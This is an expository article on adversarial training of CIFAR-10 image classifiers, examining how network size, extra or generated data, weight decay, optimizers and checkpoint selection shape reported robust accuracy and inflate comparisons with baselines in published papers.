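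*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) applied one recipe for plain adversarial training to twelve Wide ResNets, with depths from 28 to 46 and width factors from 10 to 20. The smallest reached 50.80% robust accuracy and the largest 53.24%. The rise was uneven, with WRN-34-15 scoring 0.06 points below the narrower WRN-34-10, but repeated runs of a single network differ by a few tenths of a point. The network's shape also mattered. WRN-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust than the shallower, wider WRN-28-20, which takes about as long to train.

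In the 2020 experiments, moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-34-10 added only 0.38 points. The SEAT and AWP papers' baselines, a WRN-32-10 and a WRN-34-10, are closer in size than that, so size explains very little of the 4.43-point gap between them.

Results from other teams suggest gains of a similar size. RobustBench lists three methods on both WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, and doubling the width raised their accuracy by 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79 points. For LAS-AT, the leaderboard's WRN-70-16 has higher clean accuracy than its WRN-34-10 by 0.68 points and higher robust accuracy by 1.35, as one would expect. Clean accuracy falls in the LAS-AT paper's own table, which may therefore mean that its two LAS-AWP networks were trained with different recipes.

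### Real images beyond the 50,000

Most early work with extra data took about 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. These images have no CIFAR-10 labels, so an ordinary classifier labels them. Adding the images raised the accuracy of all twelve networks in the 2020 study by 7.34 to 8.49 points. The smallest network trained with the extra images reached 58.41%, over five points more than the largest trained without them.

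These comparisons change the length of training along with the data. Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained for 200 passes without extra images and for 400 with them, where one pass means 50,000 training images, whatever their source. They also varied the number of passes on WRN-28-10, with these robust accuracies in percent:

| Passes | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
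| 50 | 47.25 | – | – |
| 100 | 49.89 | 53.20 | 3.31 |
| 200 | 50.80 | 57.37 | 6.57 |
| 400 | 50.16 | 58.41 | 8.25 |
| 800 | – | 56.98 | – |

Longer training alone cannot produce the gain, since going from 200 to 400 passes lowered accuracy without extra images. But the extra images have their full effect only with longer training, so their measured benefit depends on which rows are compared. The best result with extra images is 7.61 points higher than the best without them, but it used a batch size of 1,024 rather than 128. With a batch size of 128 in both cases, the gain is 5.91 points.

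Accuracy also depends on which extra images are used and what share of each batch they make up. When the team used another classifier to select a new set of 500,000 images from the same collection, accuracy rose from 58.41% to 59.12%. A set of one million gave 58.89%, probably because the additional images fitted the ten classes less well. With the original set, increasing the share of extra images in each batch from 50% to 70% raised accuracy by 0.95 percentage points.

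### MART with and without extra images

MART's leaderboard entry, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra images, has a robust accuracy 5.19 points higher than the MART WRN-34-10 trained without them in the AWP and LAS-AT papers. Extra images are enough to explain the difference. When Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 with MART, adding extra images raised its robust accuracy from 51.93% to 58.25%.

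RST is a fairer comparison for MART because both use the same type of network and the same number of extra images. RST's robust accuracy is 3.24 points higher.

Extra images can also remove a method's advantage. In the 2020 experiments, MART was 1.13 points better than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone but 0.16 points worse with extra images. TRADES kept nearly all of its lead, which fell from 1.11 points to 1.04. In an extreme case, the accuracy of a WRN-70-16 trained with MART and extra images fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks. That is a drop of 10.45 points, compared with the 7.46 that Jia and colleagues found for MART on WRN-34-10.

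### Images from generative models

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images. Gowal and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. The model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the labels again came from an ordinary classifier.

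Adding one million generated images to the training data raised the accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 6.29 points when both versions were trained for 400 passes. The generator has no information beyond the original training set, but the team attributes the gain to its images being both diverse and different from the originals. To check this, they found each generated image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other generated images. The neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%, so the generator was not simply copying its training set. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the shares were 90.34% and 3.91%.

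The choice of generator can have a large effect on robust accuracy. With one million generated images, WRN-28-10 reached between 55.37% and 60.73%, depending on which of five generators produced them. The lowest figure came from blurry images drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class. A later diffusion model had a similarly large effect on WRN-70-16. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with 50 million images, while Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million. Both used 2,000 epochs and batches of 1,024, but other settings may have differed.

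The models in the 100-million column of the first table were again trained with both a hundred times as many generated images and five times as many passes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the additional 2.65 points for WRN-28-10 comes from the new images. The combined effect is large enough for a smaller model to beat a larger one. ResNet-18 with 100 million generated images scores 1.36 points higher than WRN-70-16 without any.

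Readers can easily miss this on RobustBench because its extra-data column covers only images from outside CIFAR-10. The leading WRN-94-16 has a cross in that column, meaning no extra data, and its 300 million synthetic images appear only in a separate note. At least 22 entries have both a cross and such a note. The best entry with a cross and no note is a WRN-34-20 with 58.09%, more than 15 points below the leader.

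### Scaling studies and the strongest networks

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 200 training runs to estimate how the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images processed during training $D$. One of their formulas is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The constants come from fitting the formula to the runs, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the step size and the TRADES factor. Enlarging only the network shrinks the first term but not the other two, so the benefit levels off unless the data grow too. With good images, the best use of ten times the compute is a network about three times as large and a little over three times as many images.

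Training takes approximately $7822\,N D$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training data. The factor is much larger than the usual 6 for language models because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because adversarial training generates an attack on every image before learning from it.

These estimates suggested that the previous record holder, the WRN-70-16 with 70.69%, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WRN-82-8 and reached 71.59%. Their model has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the WRN-70-16. It was also trained on better generated images, so the 0.90-point gain may not come entirely from the smaller size and longer training.

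The next table lists the number of parameters and images used for the strongest results, both in millions, and the accuracies in percent. The 2023 network is the previous record holder. ViT stands for vision transformer, a design that divides the image into small patches and relates every patch to all the others.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Images processed | Clean | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
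| WRN-70-16 (2023) | 267 | 50 | 100 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 300 | about 340 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16 | about 365 | 300 | 500 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 50 | 300 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 | 500 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The size of WRN-94-16 is extrapolated from the sizes of WRN-70-16 and WRN-82-16 (316 million parameters for the latter). By the formula above, training WRN-94-16 took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, seven times as many as training the 2023 network. In June 2026, Wang still listed WRN-94-16 as first on the leaderboard.

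The two transformers come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Neither is on the leaderboard, but ViT-L/2's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.26 points higher than WRN-94-16's. At the training speed the paper reports, ViT-L/2 took about 43 hours to train on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI processors.

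Much of this record comes from long training. After 2,000 passes on the same images, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% robust accuracy and ViT-L/2 reached 72.17%, so more than tripling the parameters added 0.86 points. Extending the training of ViT-L/2 to 10,000 passes added 2.80 points. The advantage of the transformer design is harder to isolate. ViT-B/2 beat the 2023 WRN-70-16 by 0.62 points with the same number of images and passes, but Wu, Song and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the TRADES factor and the amount of label smoothing.

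More compute alone will not raise robust accuracy much further with this approach. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, several hundred million times the compute used for WRN-94-16.

### Networks with the same name

A name such as WRN-28-10 fixes a network's depth and width but leaves open other details, such as the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Gowal and colleagues (2020) compared six activation functions on WRN-28-10. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1, raised accuracy by 0.60 points without extra images and 1.13 with them. ELU, another smooth function, lowered accuracy by 1.60 and 1.93 points respectively. Neither choice changes the number of weights, yet each can shift the result by as much as a new method does.

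Changing how the layers are arranged can also affect the result. On the leaderboard, a modified WRN-70-16 called RaWRN-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the standard design. Both models have 267 million parameters and were trained with 50 million generated images.

### Does a gain on ResNet-18 survive on a large network?

Some methods keep their gains on a larger model. In the SEAT paper, weight averaging beat plain adversarial training by 6.93 points on ResNet-18 and 7.50 on WRN-32-10. TRADES's lead went from 3.83 points to 4.02, but MART's shrank from 3.76 to 2.03. All these gains depend on the paper's unusually low baseline, but it was low on both networks, so comparing the two sizes is still informative.

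Rankings can also change with model size. RobustBench lists two methods from 2022 on both ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, without extra images. On ResNet-18, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* leads *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* by 1.42 points (52.48% to 51.06%), but on WRN-34-10 it trails by 0.23 points (57.81% to 58.04%). The 0.23-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the lead on ResNet-18 does not carry over to the larger model.

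Another reversal is less convincing. With one million generated images, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) is 0.31 points ahead of *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) on WRN-28-10, but 0.85 points behind on WRN-70-16. According to Wu, Song and colleagues, the 2022 paper trained its WRN-70-16 for 400 passes and the 2021 paper for 800, so the 2022 paper's larger network may have needed more training.

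Extra data may shrink a technique's gain more than a larger model does. In Gowal and colleagues (2020), weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by up to 1.51 points when it was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but by at most 0.73 points with 500,000 extra images. The effect also depended on the averaging parameter $\tau$. With $\tau=0.999$, averaging raised accuracy by 1.41 points without the extra images and lowered it by 1.25 points with them. The runs with extra images had a quarter as many training steps, so the same $\tau$ gave more influence to weights from early in training.

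A plausible reason for the smaller benefit is that extra images already reduce overfitting, leaving less for weight averaging to correct. The same could be true of AWP, which is also designed to narrow the gap between training and test robustness. If so, experiments on CIFAR-10 without extra images test such methods where they help most.

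## How much of a result comes from ordinary training settings?

Ordinary training settings can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points, even when the method, network and data are fixed. Weight decay is one of the most influential settings, and it is easy to overlook because it has almost no effect on clean accuracy.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the training settings of 21 published methods, taken from their papers and code. Training ran for 30 to 300 passes through the data, with batches of 32 to 256 images and starting learning rates of 0.01 to 0.3. Four methods used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴.

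The team then varied one setting at a time on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, without extra data. Their default recipe was plain adversarial training for 110 passes, with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to a tenth of its value after pass 100 and again after pass 105. They tested the networks at 8/255 with PGD-10 and, for most settings, the standard version of AutoAttack. They report averages over several seeds only for TRADES, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the other runs may be due to chance.

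### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. Without momentum, a step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta L+\lambda\theta\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. A weight stays large only if the gradient of the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. Most recipes also use a momentum of 0.9, which lets each gradient go on acting in later steps and makes the pull about ten times as strong. At a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would then shrink the weights by about 18% per pass if nothing opposed it, and a decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ by about 4%.

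The table shows what Pang and colleagues found for plain adversarial training. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
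| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, the highest of the three weight decay values gives 5.76 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than the lowest, while clean accuracy varies by only 0.27 points. Doubling the network's width adds at most 1.15 points. A ResNet-18 trained with the default recipe reaches 48.51%, which beats the much larger WRN-34-10 trained with the lowest weight decay and nearly equals the WRN-34-10 trained with the middle value.

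A team could publish a gain of three points or more without any new method by training its own network with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the baseline with 2 × 10⁻⁴. That gain would be more than twice AWP's gain over plain adversarial training.

### Why robustness reacts more than clean accuracy

Pang and colleagues found that networks trained with a low weight decay learn faster at first, but their robust accuracy on test images also starts to fall earlier. They also plotted slices through the space of images around a few examples. With a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the nearest misclassified point was farther from the original image.

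The second observation is consistent with the split of robust error into natural and boundary error. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each unaltered image lies, so the boundary can move much closer to many images without changing clean accuracy. Raising the weight decay of WRN-34-10 from the lowest value to the highest reduces natural error by 0.20 points and boundary error, measured with AutoAttack, by 5.56 points.

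Early overfitting alone does not explain the difference. For the two smaller weight decays, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate after epochs 40 and 45, just before robust accuracy would have started to fall. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with 5 × 10⁻⁴ but remained less robust. Networks trained on unaltered images also ended with similar clean accuracies for all three values. They conclude that robustness is harder to achieve than clean accuracy and therefore more sensitive to settings. This describes the pattern well but does not explain why stronger weight decay should widen the margins.

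### Other settings

The next table shows the effect of other changes to the default recipe on WRN-34-10, in percent. Pang and colleagues used only PGD-10 to test the effect of batch size.

| Change | Clean | PGD-10 | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Adam instead of SGD | 81.00 | 52.54 | 46.52 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 80.72 | 50.32 | 45.79 |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.1 | 86.29 | 50.17 | – |
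| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47 | 55.49 | – |
| Milder training attacks, as in FAT | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| Attacks with stored batch statistics | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| Learning rate rising over the first 20 passes | 86.41 | 56.28 | 51.75 |

The optimizer matters about as much as weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum applies one learning rate to all weights, while Adam and AdamW scale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Compared with SGD, Adam and AdamW lowered WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points. On ResNet-18, Adam lowered robust accuracy by 4.47 points while raising clean accuracy by 0.68, so choosing the optimizer by clean accuracy would have produced the less robust network. Pang and colleagues tried only one starting learning rate for Adam and AdamW,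 so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Larger batches reduce robust accuracy mainly when the learning rate stays the same. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.43 points, but by only 1.11 when the learning rate also rose fourfold. Weight decay may explain part of the larger drop. With batches of 512, each pass through the training data has a quarter as many steps, so the decay is applied a quarter as often. This is like using a decay of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ with batches of 128. The accuracy with batches of 512 and the original learning rate, 50.17%, lies between those for decays of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ (49.45% and 52.08%). Batches of 256 correspond to a decay of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and their accuracy of 52.90% also falls in the expected interval. Raising the weight decay instead of the learning rate would test this explanation.

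Label smoothing raised robust accuracy slightly, by up to 0.81 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 and 0.73 on ResNet-18. The experiment by Ma and colleagues showed that it can also mask gradients. On ResNet-18, the gain was smaller under a 1,000-step attack with the CW loss, where accuracy rose from 50.55% without smoothing to 50.90% at best. Pang and colleagues themselves advise careful testing of any defence that uses label smoothing.

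Papers also differ in how they run batch normalization while creating the attacks for training. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's internal values using their mean and variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the current batch and updates a stored average. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored average. Mądry and colleagues used training mode, while Zhang and colleagues used evaluation mode for TRADES. Across six kinds of network, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. Clean accuracy was therefore more sensitive to this setting than robust accuracy was, unlike with weight decay.

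The gains from individual settings are not additive. With weight decay already at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the best combination of label smoothing, batch-normalization mode and activation function gained only 0.82 points on WRN-34-10, about as much as label smoothing alone.

### How TRADES overtook newer methods

By 2020, published results conflicted on whether TRADES was better than plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had found that it was, Rice and colleagues (2020) found the reverse, and Gowal and colleagues (2020) again found TRADES better. The three teams had used different weight decays, and Pang and colleagues say in the slides for their paper that none of them was wrong.

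The table below combines the settings from the slides with the AutoAttack accuracies that Pang and colleagues measured for the WRN-34-10 models they trained with those weight decays. The attack radius is 8/255, and both methods use training mode for batch normalization.

| Comparison | Decay, TRADES | Decay, PGD-AT | AA, TRADES (%) | AA, PGD-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.94 | 48.72 |
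| Rice and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.94 | 52.19 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.83 | 52.19 |

Changing only the weight decay is enough to reproduce all three conclusions. TRADES leads by about two points when both methods use the same weight decay, and trails by more than one point when only the other method uses the better value.

Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on two networks, changing only the weight decay, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.99 to 3.80 points, depending on the network, the radius and the batch-normalization mode. They describe the gain as about 4%, but only the largest gain is close to that.

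The change was enough to put a method from 2019 at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for networks trained without extra data. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the retrained WRN-34-20 reached 54.39% robust accuracy, and the retrained WRN-34-10 averaged 53.94% over five seeds. The best competing result was 53.74%, from a WRN-34-20 trained with a 2020 method, and FAT reached 53.51%.

The gain was smaller when measured against the released TRADES network. At a radius of 0.031, that network had a robust accuracy of 53.08%, while the retrained one averaged 54.28%, or 1.20 points more. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with the original weight decay, they got at most 51.85%, more than a point below the released network. A new method can therefore look a point better simply because it is compared with a retrained baseline instead of the published weights.

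The effect is weaker in some faster forms of adversarial training. The same change in weight decay raised accuracy by 1.07 points for FastAT, which attacks each image in one step, and by 1.42 points for FreeAT, which reuses gradients. Both used far fewer training passes, which may have given the weight decay less time to take effect.

### Baselines in the MART, SEAT and LAS-AT papers

Many papers copy a baseline's accuracy from an earlier publication or train the baseline with its original settings. The new method then benefits from later improvements in training that the baseline lacks, although either choice can look fair because it respects the work of the baseline's inventors.

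The MART paper mixes these practices. For the main comparison on ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³. That decay is seven times the usual 5 × 10⁻⁴, but each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the decay times the learning rate, and that product is 30% lower than in the default recipe of Pang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues took the settings specific to each baseline from "their original papers", including a factor of 4 for the TRADES penalty, although Zhang and colleagues had obtained their most robust network with a factor of 6.

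In the MART paper's results on WRN-34-10, part of the baseline for plain adversarial training seems to be copied from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper. The baseline's clean accuracy of 87.30% and its 56.10% under the one-step attack FGSM both match the 2017 figures. The smaller ResNet-18 in the MART paper scores higher under FGSM, at 61.89%, which would be odd if one team had trained both networks. The WRN-34-10 baseline's accuracy under PGD-20 is 52.68%, nearly seven points above the 2017 figure, so that entry must come from another network. MART's lead of 11.41 points under FGSM therefore probably compares networks from different years. Its lead under PGD-20 is smaller, at 5.88 points.

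The LAS-AT paper shows how much a copied baseline can add to a gain. One of its tables lists plain adversarial training at 45.8% under PGD-20, a 2017 figure copied from the FAT paper, which quotes it. LAS reaches 55.61% in that table, a gain of 9.81 points. In the main table, LAS gains 1.41 points over plain adversarial training, which reaches 55.08% under the same attack and on the same type of network.

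LAS-AT reports that, for its main table, it trained the baselines according to their original papers and its own networks with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The TRADES baseline seems to have used 5 × 10⁻⁴ too, because its 53.40% under AutoAttack is much closer to what Pang and colleagues measured for TRADES with that weight decay (about 53.8%) than with 2 × 10⁻⁴ (50.94% or 51.54%). If LAS-TRADES had been given a better weight decay than TRADES, the 0.75-point difference between them would mean little.

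The SEAT paper trains TRADES and MART with a learning rate that drops in steps, following the official MART code, but trains SEAT with one that falls gradually, so the comparison changes the schedule along with the method. The paper's baseline is also weak, with plain adversarial training reaching only 48.17%. Weight decay is unlikely to be the reason, since the stated value for WRN-32-10, 7 × 10⁻⁴, is higher than the usual one. The schedule or the choice of checkpoint is a more likely cause.

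MART also shows no clear advantage over plain adversarial training when both use the same weight decay. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained WRN-34-10 with both methods, using a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but different schedules. Plain adversarial training averaged 50.01% under AutoAttack and MART averaged 49.96%. They used only an eighth of the test images, so they could have missed a true difference of a point or two. MART's clean accuracy was 7.73 points lower, a much larger gap than in the other comparisons.

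Some later papers treat their baselines more carefully. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains every method with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but tunes only the new method's specific parameters and takes those of the baselines from their original papers. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, gives the advantage to the baselines instead, tuning and adjusting them for individual datasets while keeping one set of parameters for the new method. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two loss functions, and removes weight averaging and ten million synthetic images from one of the methods so that their effects are not attributed to the loss.

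### Have recipes converged?

Four papers from 2026 use the same weight decay but differ in other settings. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* uses nearly the same recipe as Pang and colleagues. *Beyond Activation Alignment* trains ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, TRADES and MART under one recipe. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao) compares over twenty fast methods, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues) compares optimizers.

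| Work | Weight decay | Batch size | Learning rate | Passes | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Error Amplification* | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 0.1 | 110 | drops at 100 and 105 |
| *Beyond Activation Alignment* | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 256 | 0.1 | 110 | drops at 55, 75 and 90 |
| Pan and Yao | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 0.1 | 100 | one rise and fall |
| Yan and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 1.0 | 100 | drops at one and two thirds |

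The remaining differences can affect robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 256 on ResNet-18 without raising the learning rate, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 1.38 points. *Beyond Activation Alignment* uses batches of 256 with the same learning rate. Pan and Yao's plain adversarial training matches the default recipe of Pang and colleagues in network type, weight decay, batch size and starting learning rate, but it reaches 44.33% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% for the default recipe. Pan and Yao use a different schedule and label smoothing of 0.4.

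Pan and Yao describe fast adversarial training as being in a "crisis of comparability". Under their common recipe, eight methods reach between 49.15% and 50.49% robust accuracy, and ordinary ten-step-style PGD training with weight averaging scores highest. Pan and Yao apply label smoothing and weight averaging to every method, and argue that neither therefore gives any method an advantage. But a shared setting can suit some methods better than others. For example, Pang and colleagues had to cut the weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for several activation functions, which did much worse with the usual value.

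The optimizer still matters in newer experiments. Yan and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 and measured a robust accuracy of 45.81% with SGD, 39.64% with AdamW and 43.86% with Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across directions. AdamW's clean accuracy was also 13.42 points below SGD's, a much larger gap than Pang and colleagues saw, so AdamW may have been poorly tuned. On wide convolutional networks, Muon matched or beat SGD, so SGD is a sound default but not always the best choice.

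*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) tested weight decay against attackers who cannot see the network's weights. In an ensemble of five networks, raising weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ lowered accuracy from 67% to 48% against attacks made on a substitute network, but raised accuracy from 34% to 45% against attacks that repeatedly query the ensemble itself. The best weight decay can therefore depend on the threat model, and the agreement on 5 × 10⁻⁴ applies to adversarial training against attackers with full access.

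## Which checkpoint was tested?

Testing the last checkpoint instead of the best one can lower the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by three to eight percentage points. Robustness on test images usually peaks during training and then declines, so one paper's result from its best checkpoint is not comparable with another's from its last. Averaging the weights, as SEAT does, also changes which network a team tests.

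### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off, so teams train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100 passes and again after 150. The network's accuracy under PGD-10 was 56.8% shortly after the first cut but averaged 48.6% over the last five passes. Clean accuracy did not reveal this decline, because it rose slightly, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end.

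*robust overfitting* (2020), the code that Rice, Wong and Kolter released with their paper, includes logs of each training epoch. The table shows results for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs, with the learning rate cut once, after epoch 60. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10, and all figures are percentages.

| Moment | Clean, test | Robust, training | Robust, test |
|---|---|---|---|
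| Last pass before the cut | 73.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| First pass after the cut | 79.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| Fifth pass after the cut (peak) | 81.1 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Last pass | 83.3 | 63.9 | 48.1 |

Before the learning rate was cut, the network was about as robust on test images as on training images. By the end of training, the gap was almost 16 points. A plausible explanation is that smaller steps let the network fit the training images more closely, which helps on new images at first, until the network starts fitting details that new images do not share. On SVHN, where training started with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the decline began before any cut, so the cut is not essential. Rice and colleagues conclude that neither classical statistics nor current ideas about deep learning fully explain the effect.

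Robust overfitting also occurred with other methods and datasets. Robust accuracy fell by 5.6 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10, by 6.1 points with one-step training, and by 6.7 points with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterwards.

Common remedies for overfitting reduced the decline without raising the peak much. Cutout, which hides a square of each training image, left the best accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 at 53.3%, the same as without it, and accuracy ended 2.1 points below that peak. In the logs, the plain run's accuracy over the last five passes averaged 3.5 points below its own peak. A paper that compared last checkpoints could therefore credit cutout with a gain that disappears when both networks are tested at their best checkpoints.

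### How early stopping changed the baseline

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the checkpoint from around the peak in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that this alone brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES. Their early-stopped network kept 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. Rice and colleagues describe the architecture as the same but give its depth as 28 layers, while the TRADES network has 34, a difference that should matter little.

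The published TRADES result also depended on early stopping. The TRADES code ends training one pass after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for 200 passes instead, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The original comparison was therefore between a TRADES network with early stopping and a baseline without it.

From this and similar comparisons, Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone could match virtually all recent improvements on plain adversarial training. AutoAttack results supported much of this claim. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, their early-stopped network ranked first in April 2020 on the AutoAttack leaderboard among defences without extra data.

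The baseline also caught up for reasons other than early stopping. Pang and colleagues point out that the network of Rice, Wong and Kolter was much more robust than the original 2017 network even without early stopping. It was also trained with a higher weight decay than TRADES, an advantage that can reverse the ranking of the two methods. The comparison shows that many published gains were no larger than the effect of choosing a better checkpoint, but not that the newer methods add nothing.

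Early stopping also helps explain why the LAS-AT paper has two very different baselines under PGD-20, the copied 45.8% and the 55.08% in its main table. For the second, Jia and colleagues used the early-stopped version of plain adversarial training. The training recipe also changed, so the 9.28-point difference overstates the effect of the checkpoint. Within a single training run, Rice, Wong and Kolter measured a fall of 8.2 points, and the next table shows a fall of 3.37 points.

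### Best and last checkpoints in the MART paper

Wang and colleagues report each method's results on WRN-34-10 for both the best and the last checkpoint, which shows how the choice affects MART's lead. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
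| MART | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

Under PGD-20, MART leads plain adversarial training by 5.88 points at the best checkpoints and by 8.08 points at the last. Its lead over TRADES is 2.16 points at the best checkpoints and 4.23 at the last. Wang and colleagues emphasize the larger leads at the last checkpoints, which they round to 8% and 4%.

MART's lead over plain adversarial training grows because its accuracy declines less. Wang and colleagues found in ResNet-18 experiments that the penalty on changed predictions reduced overfitting after about 80 epochs. This helps anyone who trains to the end, but early stopping gives the baseline much of the same protection without extra training, so comparing the best checkpoints is fairer. Even then, MART's lead under PGD and CW often disappears under AutoAttack.

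### Ways of choosing a checkpoint

A team can test the last checkpoint, stop at a point fixed in advance, or choose the checkpoint with the highest score. A team that chooses by score can compute it on the test set or on a validation set, a group of images kept out of both training and the final test. It must also decide which attack to use.

The last checkpoint's accuracy depends on how long training continues after the learning rate falls. The default recipe of Pang and colleagues ends ten passes after the first cut, while that of Rice, Wong and Kolter continues for another 100. A short schedule can end close to peak accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained a network with one-step attacks for 50 passes, using a learning rate that rose and then fell, and its final accuracy was 46.8%, compared with a best accuracy of 46.3% for a 200-pass run with sudden cuts. Two papers can therefore both report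 the last checkpoint even though training in one of them in effect stopped early.

Pang and colleagues list the settings of 21 published methods and mark only two, TRADES and the method of Rice, Wong and Kolter, as stopping training early. The accuracy of the last checkpoint also depends partly on chance. In the *robust overfitting* log, accuracy over the last five passes ranged from 48.1% to 50.1%, and the final pass had the lowest.

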